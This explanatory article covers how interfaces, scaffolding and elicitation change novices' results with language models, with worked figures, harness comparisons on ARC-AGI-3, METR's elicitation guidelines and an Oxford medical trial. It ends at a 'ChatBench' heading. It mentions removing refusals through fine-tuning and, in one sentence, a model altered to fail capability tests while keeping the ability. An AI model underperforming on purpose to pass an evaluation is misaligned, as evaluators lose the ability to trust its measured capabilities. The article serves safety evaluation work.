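# How interfaces, prompting support and error checks change what novices get from language models, and how to measure it

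## What novices, scaffolding, elicitation and uplift mean

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request; ChatGPT and Gemini are chat services that run on such models. Many people ask these services questions about fields they have no training in. How much help they get depends on the model, how they put the question, what the screen shows them, and whether anything catches a wrong answer before they act on it. Designers of public tools study these conditions to make their tools more helpful. AI safety researchers also study them to learn how far an untrained person could get in a dangerous task with a model's help.

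In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 American adults, none of them health professionals, to take a health question of their own to two chatbots. Suppose one of them had unexplained lower back pain, as an interviewee in an earlier round of the research did. The first chatbot is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in an ordinary conversation window, with no extra instructions or tuning. He describes the pain in one sentence, and the chatbot answers only that sentence. He doesn't mention that the pain runs down one leg, because he doesn't know it matters. The second chatbot runs on a version of the same model that the researchers tuned to ask for missing facts, and one of its clarifying questions leads him to mention the leg pain. These questions appear in the left column, under his message, and the best answer so far appears in the right column.

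Each participant used both chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated the second chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns. The researchers changed both the model's tuning and the layout, so the interface alone may not explain the preference. Participants also rated how the conversation felt to them, not whether the answers were right.

The man with the sore back is a *novice*, a person with little or no training in the subject of the task, however skilled he is with language models. He had his first conversation in *plain chat*, an ordinary conversation window with nothing added, which is the usual comparison condition in studies. The clarifying questions and the second column are *scaffolding*, which is anything a designer adds around a model to shape its use, including templates, guided steps, tools, checks and agent programs (software that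 lets a model carry out a series of actions by itself).

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing effort, further training or a skilled user. The man does some of this when he types his question, and the Google researchers did some when they tuned the model. The *elicitation conditions* are all the circumstances in which the model gave its help: model version, interface, user training, tools, time, budget and safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse or limit certain requests). The same person may get different help if any of these conditions changes.

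Plain chat can leave a novice to work out which parts of a reply matter most. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, reproduces a May 2026 reply from ChatGPT-5.5 to a vague question about dizziness. The reply mixed self-care advice, warnings about when to seek urgent care, and a request for more information. A doctor would know which part to act on first. The paper argues that a few targeted questions and brief safety advice may be better when the patient has given so little information.

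Even if the man asks good questions, the model may give him a wrong answer. An *error-checking layer* is a part of the system that tests an answer or an action and warns, corrects or blocks before the novice relies on it. For example, a program could compare the advice about his back with a clinical guideline before showing it to him. Without such help, he may fall into *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong answers, or *under-reliance*, which means rejecting or ignoring its right ones. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) compared a side-panel chat assistant with guidance placed directly on a piece of software's controls. It found that some chat users took a plausible explanation as sufficient and did not check it against what was on the screen, which can easily lead to over-reliance.

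### Two kinds of inexperience

Someone can be new to a subject but not to chatbots, or the other way around. A hospital doctor who has never opened a chatbot is an expert in medicine but a beginner with the tool. A software engineer who writes prompts all day but never took a biology class counts as a novice for any biology task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats subject expertise and chatbot experience as separate features of the population that a study has to define.

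Some studies mix access to a model with experience or training in using one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, but some of their participants had already worked on evaluating models or writing prompts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), one group received both access to language models and training in using them, so the comparison with an internet-only group measures the combined effect of access and training.

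Participants' prior experience with AI could matter a good deal for the result. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. One of them, from an AI company, expected little benefit for a complete beginner who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. This is one practitioner's guess, and nobody in the interviews put a number on it. If it is roughly right, a study that recruits only newcomers to chatbots will measure a small effect for a model that experienced users would find very useful.

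### Four scores

Suppose researchers give the same tasks to three groups of novices, and then to the model alone. All the figures are invented.

| Who does the tasks | Share of tasks correct |
|---|---|
| Novices with ordinary resources | 20% |
| Novices with the model in plain chat | 30% |
| Novices with the model and scaffolding | 50% |
| The model alone | 70% |

Ordinary resources are whatever people would have without the model, which in most studies means the internet. Search engines now place model-written answers above their results, so researchers have to take steps to keep models out of the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to search through Google's plain "Web" tab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used firewalls to block all known language-model tools on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. Paskov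 and colleagues learned from their interviews that other studies give the comparison group alternative software or access to human experts. Better resources in the comparison group leave less room for the model to improve performance.

*Uplift* is how much access to a model changes people's performance, compared with the resources they would otherwise have. It is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points in plain chat and 50 − 20 = 30 points with scaffolding. The model is the same in both cases, so a claim such as "this model gives novices an uplift of 10 points" is incomplete unless it names the interface. The effect of the scaffolding is the difference between the two groups that had the model, 50 − 30 = 20 points.

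*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the word "uplift" implies improvement, though the effect can be negative. If novices scored 15% with the model and 20% without it, the uplift would be minus 5 points. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which implies no direction. It also notes that organizations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which doesn't involve human users.

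The *model-alone score* is what the model scores when it gets the task directly, typically on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The *interaction gap* is the model-alone score minus the score of novices using the same model on the same tasks: 70 − 30 = 40 points in plain chat, and 70 − 50 = 20 points with scaffolding. In a medical test, part of the gap comes from facts that novices never tell the model. A benchmark question includes the whole case in writing, while the man with the sore back has to know which parts of his case to mention.

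This kind of gap also appears in real studies. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models got 42.2% right and the best model alone got 60.5%, a difference of 18 points. This comparison fits the definition only approximately, because the novices could choose among several models. The researchers suggest that novices fell short of the models partly because they relied on them too little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard short questions, novices with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1%.

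The model-alone score can change with the software around the model. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system for medical triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Its software picks a clinical guideline that fits the patient's description and has the model answer all the guideline's assessment questions in parallel. With no human user in either condition, the system chose the right level of care in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for the raw model.

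The *elicitation gap* is the model-alone score under the strongest known elicitation minus the model-alone score under the elicitation actually used. If the guideline system is the strongest elicitation known for that task, testing only the raw model leaves a gap of 48 points. Suppose better prompting raised the invented model-alone score from 70% to 80%. The earlier measurement would then have an elicitation gap of 10 points, and the interaction gap in plain chat would grow from 40 to 50 points even though novices did nothing differently. The designers of a measurement therefore have to choose how much elicitation to allow and defend that choice.

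### Points, ratios and odds

Studies report the same result in three ways. Here, p₁ is the share correct in one group and p₀ is the share correct in the comparison group.

- The percentage-point difference, which statisticians call the risk difference, is p₁ − p₀.
- The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀. "Risk" here means only probability, even where the outcome is a good one.
- The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

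Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. A group that gets 20% of answers right has one success for every four failures, so its odds are 0.25. The odds are about 0.43 at 30%, 1 at 50% and about 2.33 at 70%.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in plain chat (30% against 20%) | 10 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| Uplift with scaffolding (50% against 20%) | 30 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
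| Effect of scaffolding (50% against 30%) | 20 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Interaction gap in plain chat (70% against 30%) | 40 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

All three measures are valid, but they can give different impressions of the same result. Novices with scaffolding succeed two and a half times as often as the comparison group, but someone who misreads the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities would say four times. Cochrane, which sets methods for reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook that this mistake is quite common in published reports. It exaggerates the effect, most of all when the outcome is common, with a probability above about 20%.

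The main result of Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio of 4.16, though their summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. The scaffolded novices in the invented example gained 30 points with almost the same odds ratio. Because an odds ratio alone can't distinguish these two cases, readers need the success rate in each group.

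A difference between groups is evidence about the model only if the groups were alike to begin with. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. If their results differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the condition is the likely cause.

Without random assignment, a difference in results may come from who chose each condition. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that let visitors pick either a structured questionnaire or a conversation with a language model. People who pick a conversation may differ in age or illness from people who pick a form, and a large sample doesn't remove those differences. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds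 to conditions, but the other ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order.

Chance also makes the size of an effect uncertain. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of many repeated studies if its assumptions hold. A wider interval means the data are compatible with a broader range of effects. For the odds ratio of 4.16, the interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so a benefit seems well supported, but its exact size remains uncertain.

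### Why the interface belongs in the result

In the invented table, a company that builds a public tool and tracks only the model-alone score sees 70%, while its customers in plain chat get 30%. An interface that adds 20 points might help those customers more than a new model that scores a few points higher. The model's own errors still matter. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and that has reached millions of users. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, varied them to obtain 960 responses, and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. Because the clinicians had already written out the cases, it is not obvious that asking the patient better questions would have fixed the advice, but an error check might have.

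People who assess dangerous capabilities calculate uplift the same way, but for them a large uplift is bad news. They have to judge whether a model would let someone without training do serious harm. Paskov and colleagues report that decision-makers increasingly rely on uplift studies when they decide on release and regulation. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that trials with novices contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply a stricter safety level to its model Claude Opus 4.

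An assessor who tests plain chat and reports 10 points has understated the risk if someone can later build the interface that yields 30. An assessor who reports the 70% benchmark score is reporting a result that no novice in the example achieved. Measuring all four scores in one trial would at least show which error is larger, but not how well people will use the model later. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies don't clearly separate how well people do with a model now from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but people who make safety decisions often want to know about performance after that practice.

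## Choosing how much elicitation a measurement should allow

The designer of a measurement has to decide how good the prompts may be, which tools the model gets, how long people may practise and how much computing to pay for. The right settings depend on the decision the result will inform. A company that wants to know whether its customers get sound health advice should watch ordinary people use the unmodified product. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers set in training, which let anyone who has them run and alter the model) has to consider the most capable person who might download them.

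Most measurements aim at one of three targets.

| Target | What the measurement allows | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use by untrained people | The product as sold, no coaching, the time people would ordinarily spend | How to design a public tool; how much benefit or accidental harm to expect now |
| Use by trained and motivated people | Practice, instruction, good software and much more time | Whether to train staff; which safeguards an online service needs against determined misuse |
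| The most that anyone could draw from the model | The best known prompts and tools, a large computing budget, fine-tuning (further training), no refusals | Whether to publish the weights; how closely to guard them; whether to claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term "maximal capability" for evaluations designed to find the most a model can do.

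A result for one target can badly mislead someone who reads it as a result for another. Suppose untrained people with a chatbot fail at nearly every step of planning a dangerous experiment, and the developer therefore publishes the weights. A skilled group could then fine-tune the model, attach better tools and get much further, and the developer couldn't take the weights back. The opposite mistake is to expect too much, as a hospital would if it assumed that the guideline-based triage system would match in its waiting room the 95% accuracy it reached in a test without patients.

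People can misread results for trained users in two ways. An employer may see that trained staff work much faster with a model and buy it for staff who will get no training. A safety assessor may treat what one motivated group achieved with a model as the most anyone could achieve, though someone could publish a better tool a few months later.

If a model completes a task fairly under even one set of conditions, it can do the task, but a failure shows only that this much effort wasn't enough. Any measured maximum is therefore a lower bound on the true one, which is why the definition of the elicitation gap refers to the strongest *known* elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and it lists more reliable elicitation as an area for research.

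### What raises a score without a new model

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts the methods into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The easiest is to reword the request, for example by telling the model to reason step by step before answering. Tools let a model run code or search the web where it would otherwise guess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

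Repeated attempts help because models don't give the same answer every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, but the user still needs a way to recognise the right answer among the 50. A program can identify it when the task is to write code that passes a test, and an expert can often identify it by reading. A novice usually can't, so a score that counts the best of many attempts is weak evidence of what a novice would get, unless the system also selects the answer.

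Long tasks require *context management*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the surrounding software has to select what to keep, shorten or discard as the work goes on. Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation they use for reasoning before they reply.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can strip out refusals, and it can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how with a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. For two possible answers a and b,

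ln(q_a / q_b) = ln(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β

Here p is the probability of an answer before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before training the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The first term on the right is then ln(0.02), or about −3.9. If β is 1, the correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one if its reward is more than about 3.9 higher. An evaluator who tried the task once or twice before training would probably have recorded a failure.

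Li and Liu call this elicitation, because the model could already reach the answer within a practical budget. They call it capability creation when training makes new behaviour reachable, for instance through demonstrations containing information the model lacked. The boundary depends on the budget, because a model that can't reach an answer in ten attempts may do so in ten thousand. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions may be measuring what the model learned from them.

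In 2023 Davidson and co-authors proposed a common unit for all such improvements, the *compute-equivalent gain*. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines it as the multiplier on training compute that would achieve an equivalent improvement. As a formula,

CEG = C₁ / C₀

where C₀ is the amount of computing that went into training the model, and C₁ is the amount that a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give an example from the 2023 work: LATS, a program that lets a model search through branching sequences of actions, had a gain of about 10. A model with LATS did about as well as a model without it that had ten times the training compute. Some other techniques fell between 10 and 100.

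These multipliers apply to particular tasks. When the evaluation organisation METR looked for agent programs to compare with its own, it found that methods such as LATS are designed for tasks where the model can submit several answers and get feedback on each. METR's tasks didn't allow that, so there was no basis for expecting a tenfold gain on them.

METR (2024) measured the effect of elicitation in a case study of 195 tasks in programming, security, research and question answering. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Both ran in the same simple agent program, though the raw model also got an example of how to act. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had a second model pick the best of eight candidate actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to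 chance. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Results from 2026 suggest that this conclusion is too reassuring, at least for long tasks.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model plays through a *harness*, the part of the scaffolding that shows it the game state and carries out its moves. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games it keeps private. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best score was 62.7%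 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses *compaction*, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

OpenAI had already shown why this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model struggled in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. Each turn, the model had to work out the game again with only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from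 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's results for Astra at each level of reasoning effort show how strongly one elicitation condition can depend on another.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
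| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness but made little difference with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had tested only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of thinking to play these games, when much of that thinking was probably making up for lost memory. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The usual headline comparison is between maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. The harnesses differ by 36 points when both use maximum effort and by 45 points when both use high effort.

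The right score depends on what the assessor wants to measure. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its own products use. The company benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what customers get, because OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, already retain reasoning and use compaction. An assessor who wants to know the most the model can do should use the 99.9% score, and the Standard harness left an elicitation gap of 37 points. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now labels the two conditions and reports them separately.

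The labels came too late to prevent some confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so about 55 points of the 92-point gap reflect a better model and the other 37 come from using a different harness.

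Other harness makers report similar jumps. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it deserves less trust than ARC Prize's tests until someone independent repeats it.

### Can a skilled person package elicitation for novices?

If software around a model can add this much, a skilled person might build it once and give it to people who could not have built it themselves. A model may also be able to build it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones.

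Their test questions came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question asks whether a character who didn't see an object move still expects to find it in its old place. The researchers gave each builder model a set of rules, an example of how to call the weaker model (mainly GPT-5.4-mini), and a sample of 195 of the 3,900 questions, with answers. The builder wrote a harness, ran it on the sample, studied the errors and revised it, typically doing about five runs. The builder could not change the weaker model. A person then ran the finished harness on the full set.

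| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with a plain prompt | 48.8% |
| The stronger GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average over 57 model-built harnesses | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best model-built harness | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a harness that people designed | 93.9% |

All 57 harnesses beat the plain prompt. Even GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from harnesses it built for itself. Builders that reasoned longer produced better harnesses, but checking against the sample more often made little difference.

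Nearly all of the harnesses forced answers into the right format and handled each type of question separately. The best ones also replaced the model with ordinary code wherever the questions followed a pattern. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. Across the runs for which the researchers had this information, the share of questions that code answered correlated with accuracy at 0.72. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the builder's understanding of the task, written as a program. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers, but it means that the 91.2% doesn't measure what GPT-5.4-mini can do.

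Harnesses can also lower a model's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, rose on average from 76.1% to 87.1% with a harness, but it scored lower with the harness than without in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Most of the losses were on benchmarks where it had already done well. Similarly, in a 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize noted that the top-scoring run of one prize-winning entry had all its extra machinery switched off.

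A harness tuned closely to one task may be useless on another. The technology blog Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness tuned to particular public games. Noqta also reports that, for the official leaderboard, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet excludes harnesses made to solve the benchmark but permits general settings that are open to every developer.

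The evidence supports the claim that a skilled builder can package elicitation for a known type of task so that the user needs no skill to run it. But these experiments had no human users, so they don't show that novices would gain as much as the model does. Only a trial with people can measure that. Every question in the experiments was complete and had a fixed set of possible answers, and the builder could learn from examples with the correct answers. A harness that improved the model's reasoning about back pain might do nothing for the man who left out his leg pain, unless it also asked him about it.

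General improvements and task-specific ones also reach novices differently. Someone who opens ChatGPT gets retained reasoning and compaction without knowing that they exist. A package for a particular dangerous task would need a builder who wants to make it and can check that it works, and checking is hard when the task involves physical laboratory work. Assessors should probably assume that general improvements will reach untrained users almost at once, but for specialised packages they have to ask who would build them and how.

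### How much effort is enough

Somebody can always find another way to raise a score, so evaluators need a reason to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends estimating the score the model would probably reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing as a motivated bad actor would use. The paper gives several reasons for not testing the model simply as it stands. Anyone with access to the weights can remove safeguards cheaply. New techniques may appear after release, when the developer has already chosen safeguards. The model might also have been altered so that it fails the tests while keeping the ability they measure.

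This standard leaves a lot open, because a motivated bad actor could be one person with a subscription and a free month, or a state agency with stolen weights and a team of engineers. The paper considers a more cautious rule, under which evaluators would put in more quality-weighted effort than any threat actor would. It rejects that rule as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways. It says the appropriate amount of effort remains an open question.

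In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to start with at least a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools, step-by-step reasoning, command-line access, and a way to handle tasks too long for the context window. Evaluators then improve the setup on practice tasks and score the model on separate test tasks, so that they don't tune the setup to the test. METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

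- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator repairs these even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice tasks and lets them stand in the final test.
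- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. The evaluator may either treat these as spurious or fix them on the practice tasks and leave the rest.

The evaluators can stop improving the setup once they have dealt with all spurious failures and every major type of failure, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests testing that declaration later by having another team try to beat the score.

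Applied to Astra, this procedure would favour the higher result. METR tells evaluators to use the best-performing version of the scaffolding they have, and lost reasoning looks like a spurious failure because a general setting fixes it. But the procedure depends on evaluators recognising which failures they can fix. People who watched GPT-5.6 Sol go back and forth on a puzzle could easily have mistaken this for a real failure to reason. METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

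METR also recommends a safety margin for improvements that come after the test, but the size of that margin is hard to justify. METR's own scaffolding work in 2024 added 8 points, and adding 8 points to Astra's 62.7% would have left it far below 99.9%. Because the tasks were different, this comparison isn't a fair test of METR's estimate, but it is a reason not to apply a margin from one kind of task to another.

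Developers make their own promises about testing in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria. One criterion asks whether the developer justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what threat actors would do, which is close to Google DeepMind's standard. Across all criteria, the frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. These scores cover everything from risk identification to governance, not just elicitation. They also measure only written commitments, and a developer may do more or less in practice.

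Their more general complaint is that many commitments use phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave an outsider unable to tell whether the developer has kept them. A promise to elicit "sufficiently" would have the same problem. A developer could instead promise to fine-tune the model, remove its refusals, use a stated amount of computing and name the harness. That would be easy to check, though it would go out of date as techniques improve. The wording now has legal consequences because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and developers can use a framework to help show compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

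*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A developer may therefore have good reason to withhold the prompts and training data behind a biology evaluation, even though outsiders can't judge the elicitation effort without them. An independent team could run METR's proposed check under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how much it raised the score.

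## Finding where a novice loses the model's help

The interaction gap measures how much of the model's help a novice loses, but not how the loss happens. The man with the sore back may never mention his leg pain. He may mention it and get bad advice, or mention it, get good advice and ignore it. He makes the same wrong decision in each case, but each case needs a different fix. Researchers can tell the cases apart by reading the conversation in three stages.

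1. *Supply*: did the novice give the model the facts it needed?
2. *Answer*: did the model then say the right thing?
3. *Adoption*: did the novice's final decision follow the right answer?

Whoever reads the transcripts needs to know the correct answer, the facts it depends on, and what the novice finally decided. A chat log on its own usually doesn't show that decision, and a reply that looks fine in isolation can still miss what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found failures in 45 of 194 conversations, most of them recognisable only alongside the user's own comments on the outcome.

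It helps to judge supply separately for the opening message and the whole conversation. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on logic problems with missing facts and found that a model could often recover from a poor first question if it kept asking. It also helps to record all three stages for every conversation, because a model sometimes gives the right answer from half the facts.

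Some of these judgments are debatable, so more than one person should make them. For *DigitalCoach* (2026), a study of models that coach people in using software, two researchers independently coded 3,241 turns of conversation and settled ambiguous cases by discussion. Larger collections need automatic coding. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers each read 100 transcripts to agree on definitions, then had models refine the method on 1,000 transcripts before analysing 10,000. The choice of judge for the model's answers can also affect the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that a model's apparent safety changes with the judge, including whether the judge is a model from the same company.

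### The Oxford medical study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. They revised each one until they agreed where the right level of care fell on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

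The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would ordinarily use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had contributed 600 responses. They chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

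| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it gets the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition is named falls from 94.9% to about 69% when a person asks the questions, and to under 34.5% in that person's written answers. At least 34 points are lost after the model has mentioned a relevant condition, compared with about 26 before. Participants adopted at most half of the right answers they saw.

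The uplift for naming conditions was negative. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the people with models succeeded, this ratio implies about 47% for the control group. For the level of care, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases. The people using them were right in under 44.2% and did not differ significantly from the control group, so any uplift was too small to detect. On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That fits the result for naming conditions but overstates the result for level of care.

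To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, so at most 21 of the 30 gave the model enough information. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 30 is wide, from roughly 36% to 70%.

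The scoring may exaggerate the gap for conditions. A longer list is more likely to include a match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more conditions when they answered alone, some of the fall from 94.9% isn't due to missing facts. The question about care doesn't have this problem because it has only one right answer, and its gap is much smaller, about 12 points or a little more.

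Models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of licensing exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### A worked example

The three stages can be put into numbers. Suppose that 100 novices use a model, and 70 of them supply enough information. The model is right in 90% of those conversations, which makes 63. It is also right in 40% of the other 30, which makes 12. So 75 novices see a right answer, and if they adopt it 60% of the time, 45 make the correct decision. As a formula,

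C = [s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀] · a

where C is the share who decide correctly, s is the share who supply enough, r₁ and r₀ are the model's accuracy with and without enough information, and a is the adoption rate for right answers.

| Change | Novices who see a right answer | Novices who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 45 |
| Everyone supplies enough | 90 | 54 |
| The model is always right | 100 | 60 |
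| Novices adopt every right answer | 75 | 75 |
| Everyone supplies enough and adopts every right answer | 90 | 90 |

The designer of this tool should start with adoption, even though 30 of the 100 novices ask poorly. Better questions would add 15 correct decisions if novices adopted every right answer, but they ignore 40% of the extra right answers, so the gain is only 9. A designer who tests a question template alone may therefore find little benefit and drop it, though it would have been useful once adoption was fixed.

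The priority reverses with different novices. Suppose that only 30 out of 100 give the model enough information, but they adopt right answers 95% of the time. About 52 then decide correctly. If they always adopted right answers, this would rise to only 55, but if they all gave enough information, it would rise to about 86. Clarifying questions would therefore help these novices more, while the novices in the original example need help with recognising and using good advice. If the model often fails even with all the facts, no change to the conversation will help much, and the designer needs a better model or harness.

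If adoption in the Oxford study was at its maximum of one half, the formula suggests that complete inputs would have raised the share of participants naming a relevant condition from 34.5% to about 48%, and that full adoption would have raised it to about 69%. But participants could have reached 69% by copying down every condition the model mentioned, because the scoring didn't penalise wrong ones. Such a list would be little help to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

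The formula leaves out novices who are right without the model's help. If 5 of the 25 who never see a right answer know it anyway, the total who are right rises to 50. The formula also treats wrong answers that novices adopt the same as wrong answers they ignore, although adopting one can harm a novice who would otherwise have been right. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether the model gave any uplift.

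### ChatBench

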